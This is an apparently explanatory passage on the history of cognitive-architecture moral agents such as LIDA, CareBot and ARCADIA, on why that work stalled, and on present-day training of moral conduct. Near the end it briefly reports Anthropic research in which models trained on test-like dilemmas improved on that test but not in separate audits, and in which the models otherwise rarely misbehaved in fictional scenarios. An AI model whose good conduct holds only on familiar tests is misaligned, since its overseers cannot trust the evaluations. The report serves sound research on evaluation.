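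Theory of mind seemed within reach. David Friedlander and Franklin had outlined a version for LIDA in 2008, and Wallach and colleagues thought it would include codelets sensitive to facial expressions. The group later worked more on how an agent might represent itself. *The pattern theory of self in artificial general intelligence* (Ryan, Agrawal and Franklin, 2020) started from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's view that a self is a pattern of many aspects. Critics had objected that this view only listed the aspects without explaining how they work together. The paper proposed a way to connect them in LIDA, but only as a concept.

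Two 2023 papers by Daqi Dong describe an agent that reports its conscious contents to others. These reports help people understand the agent, whereas a theory of mind would help the agent understand people. They could still be useful in a hospital. If a robot rolled past a crying patient and reported that the late lunch had won the competition for broadcast, engineers would know why it had not stopped. But the report would leave out whatever had lost the competition, so engineers could not learn from it that the patient had been a close second.

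Language had the furthest to go. In 2010, Wallach and his co-authors expected to represent words as nodes in perceptual memory and to produce speech with action templates. The group's 2018 paper was about learning what the alarm calls of vervet monkeys mean. This was a sensible place to start because the monkeys have different calls for different predators. But an agent that understands the call for a leopard is still far from being able to argue with itself about whether copying software is stealing.

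Researchers made more progress on imagination, which the architect with the wooded lot relied on. For a 2023 dissertation, Kugele built a version of LIDA that combines neural networks with symbols and can form mental images. The dissertation includes an agent for a mental rotation experiment, in which people typically judge whether two shapes match when one is turned. A moral agent could use the same ability to picture the results of an action, but it would also need to recognise which results were bad.

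### Where the three authors went

Wallach and Allen soon turned to limiting what machines may do. In *Framing Robot Arms Control* (2013), they applied their earlier concepts of autonomy and robot ethics to military robots and proposed a first step towards restricting weapons that can start lethal attacks on their own. Wallach then worked mainly on governing new technologies, the subject of his 2015 book *A Dangerous Master*. Allen continued to write about machines and good judgment. In *Engineered Wisdom for Learning Machines* (2022), he and Brett Karlan treated practical wisdom as something engineers should support in both machines and their users.

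Franklin worked on LIDA for the rest of his life. He was advising Kugele on the dissertation when his health failed, and he died in 2023, aged about 91. As of September 2026, the latest papers in the University of Memphis's online collection of CCRG papers were from 2023, though the collection may not cover work with LIDA by researchers elsewhere.

### Nine systems and little in common

LIDA was not the only cognitive architecture to stall at small moral experiments. In 2025 Hajdas, a student at Delft University of Technology, reviewed every implemented system he could find that used such an architecture for moral reasoning. Besides the LIDA, CLARION and Soar systems, there were six:

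| Architecture | The moral choice | How its developers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | A storytelling robot argues for wearing masks, but stops insisting if the user reports an allergy | 64 people used it and filled in questionnaires |
| DIARC | A robot that photographs rooms to check social distancing refuses to do so in a bathroom | They checked whether it refused and could explain why |
| Cogent | A simulated drone decides whether to strike when civilians may die | They inspected its reasoning |
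| eBICA | Agents hit, yield to, greet or ignore one another | They compared groups of agents with groups that included people |
| MONE | An agent learns whether to eat an apple that belongs to someone else | They compared it with findings about the brain |
| ARCADIA | An agent resists picking up a forbidden key | They checked whether it resisted |

Each of the nine systems used a different architecture, and no two shared a benchmark. Most could choose only among a few actions that their programmers had written in advance. Only MONE's moral norms changed with experience. Of the six systems meant as artificial moral agents, only the ACT-R robot went through a dedicated validation study. All three models of human judgment did better on validation because they could be compared with findings from psychology and neuroscience.

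Researchers tend to use their own architectures, which is a simpler explanation for the lack of overlap than Hajdas's suggestion that these architectures are hard to learn. In at least six of the nine studies, someone who helped create the architecture also built the moral system. Sun did so with CLARION and Franklin with LIDA, and the eBICA study introduced the architecture it used. Knowledge therefore stayed within each team, and nobody found out whether a rival architecture would have done the same job better.

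The review is a bachelor's thesis that Hajdas completed alone in ten weeks. He acknowledged that he did not verify what the original researchers reported and that he might have missed relevant work. MoralDM, for instance, is not among the nine. He also meant to exclude systems that use neural networks, yet he included MONE (Moral Neural Engine), which simulates parts of the brain. The number nine is therefore approximate. The finding that the experiments were small is more certain, because several of the original researchers said so.

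Two peer-reviewed surveys from 2020 were broader. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by José-Antonio Cervantes and colleagues, reviewed two decades of models of every kind and concluded that such agents were far from being able to replace human judgment in difficult, surprising or ambiguous situations. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues, classified systems by their ethical theory and by technical and non-technical aspects of their design. Only two of Hajdas's nine systems appear in the survey by Cervantes and colleagues, so Hajdas's review and theirs covered largely different work, yet both found the field immature. Cognitive architectures were therefore unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

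### Self-control in ARCADIA

ARCADIA, developed by Paul Bello and Will Bridewell, is the closest current counterpart to the LIDA proposal. Its components work in parallel, and in each cycle one item becomes the focus of attention and is available to all of them. This is much like a global workspace, but ARCADIA selects the item using a task-dependent list of priorities, whereas LIDA's coalitions compete by activation.

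Bello and Bridewell (2017), in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, objected that AI researchers had come to think of an agent as anything that acts to maximise reward. Lawyers and scholars in other fields connect agency with accountability, and Bello and Bridewell wanted to build agents that people could hold responsible. This is a more ambitious aim than that of Wallach and Allen, who deliberately kept blame out of their definition of an artificial moral agent.

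Their next step towards it, *Self-control on the Path toward Artificial Moral Agency*, was a model of resisting temptation. They began with self-control because they thought every ethical theory depends on it. A utilitarian who gives in to each impulse will not maximise welfare, and someone who cannot resist stealing will not keep a duty not to steal. According to Hajdas, the agent moves around a simple grid, where carrying a green key to its base counts as moral and picking up a yellow key on the way counts as immoral. It succeeds if it delivers the green key and leaves the yellow one alone.

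The agent succeeded, but its designers had programmed in the conflict between the two keys, so it did not have to work out that taking the yellow one was wrong. Bello and Bridewell acknowledged that the prototype was incomplete and wanted later versions to represent desires better and let the system's priorities meaningfully influence its attention. Attention, the feature that makes ARCADIA interesting for this purpose, therefore did less in the experiment than they intended.

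A harder test would tempt the ARCADIA agent repeatedly. In LIDA, repetition weakens objections, so the employee who keeps thinking about Photoshop may eventually copy it. If the ARCADIA agent went past a yellow key at every step and still never took one, it would have a kind of self-control that LIDA's design does not guarantee.

### Why the work stopped

One reason is that LIDA's developers had left metacognition and language until last. Wallach and colleagues presumed that people use language and inner speech to examine their own moral rules, so an agent would need both to do the same. In 2016 the software could not yet deliberate, so nobody could start on the later stages.

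This does not explain the lack of moral attention codelets, because the software could already run attention codelets. A programmer could have written twenty moral ones for a simulated ward and counted what they missed. Nobody published such a study, probably more because of the people involved than the technology. Franklin's group was small and was trying to model the whole mind, and Wallach and Allen, who had brought the moral questions to the collaboration, had moved on to other work.

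The amount of work would also have discouraged a larger group. If a moral agent needed 5,000 codelets, and each took one working day to write and test, one programmer working 230 days a year would need almost 22 years, not counting the time spent retesting old codelets whenever a new one joined the competition. Wallach and his co-authors had hoped to share such work. They pointed out that LIDA is modular, so its designers could use the best memory or perception module from another laboratory, as long as it could exchange information with LIDA's nodes. The systems in Hajdas's review suggest that such sharing rarely happened.

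Wallach and colleagues worried more about scaling. They wrote in 2011 that nobody could know whether such a system would cope with complex surroundings full of other agents until someone had built one. Their worry was reasonable, but scaling cannot be why LIDA's moral work ended when it did. The project stopped long before it was large enough for scaling problems to end it. In CareBot's main example, only two coalitions competed.

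The lack of tests probably did more damage. If CareBot had noticed distress twice as often as a simpler robot, other researchers would have had a reason to adopt LIDA. If it had done worse, Franklin's group would have learned which part to change. Without such a comparison, researchers had no result to build on, and the same was true for most of the other systems.

Some philosophers doubted that anyone should build moral machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists had given, including preventing harm, earning public trust and learning more about human morality. They found none of them convincing and argued that commercial development should stop until someone offered better ones. On preventing harm, they thought that people want robots to be safe, and that a robot can be safe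 without reasoning about morality.

Their argument is persuasive for a machine whose designers can foresee most of what it will meet. A robot with weak motors that only carries trays can be safe without any idea of right and wrong. But Wallach and colleagues were writing about machines whose designers can no longer predict what they will do in new situations. The safety of those machines may depend on their ability to recognise harm. The critique came four years after CareBot, so it cannot have ended the LIDA work, though it may have discouraged others from continuing it.

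Language models that could discuss moral questions at length did not exist in 2015, but once they did, there was little reason to go back to writing moral knowledge by hand. Franklin's group had started to move toward learned systems by 2020, when *"Conscious" Multi-Modal Perceptual Learning for Grounded Simulation-Based Cognition* combined LIDA with generative neural networks. Hajdas's review cannot show how many others did the same, because he set out to exclude neural networks. Still, the timing suggests that the work stopped because the team was small, its software was unfinished and it had no test results, and that the success of learned systems then kept anyone from resuming it.

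### How developers teach moral conduct now

Companies that deploy AI models now shape the models' moral conduct mainly through training. They start with a language model that has learned a great deal about human morality from text, and train it further on written principles and examples of good behaviour.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models then almost never misbehaved in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train them on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the models' results on the test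 but not in separate audits. Judging a moral agent by the scenarios its designers had in mind can therefore be misleading, and the developers of most of the nine systems judged theirs this way.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its principles in the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its models should normally treat instructions as the best guide to what people want, within limits that OpenAI sets, and use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles.

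In Wallach and Allen's terms, these methods are hybrids, because people write the principles and the model learns how to apply them from examples. They avoid the need to write thousands of codelets, but they make individual decisions harder to explain. If a LIDA robot ignored a crying patient, an engineer could look up which coalition had won and by how much. A trained language model has no comparable record, so its developers have to work out why it made a decision by examining its behaviour or studying the network.
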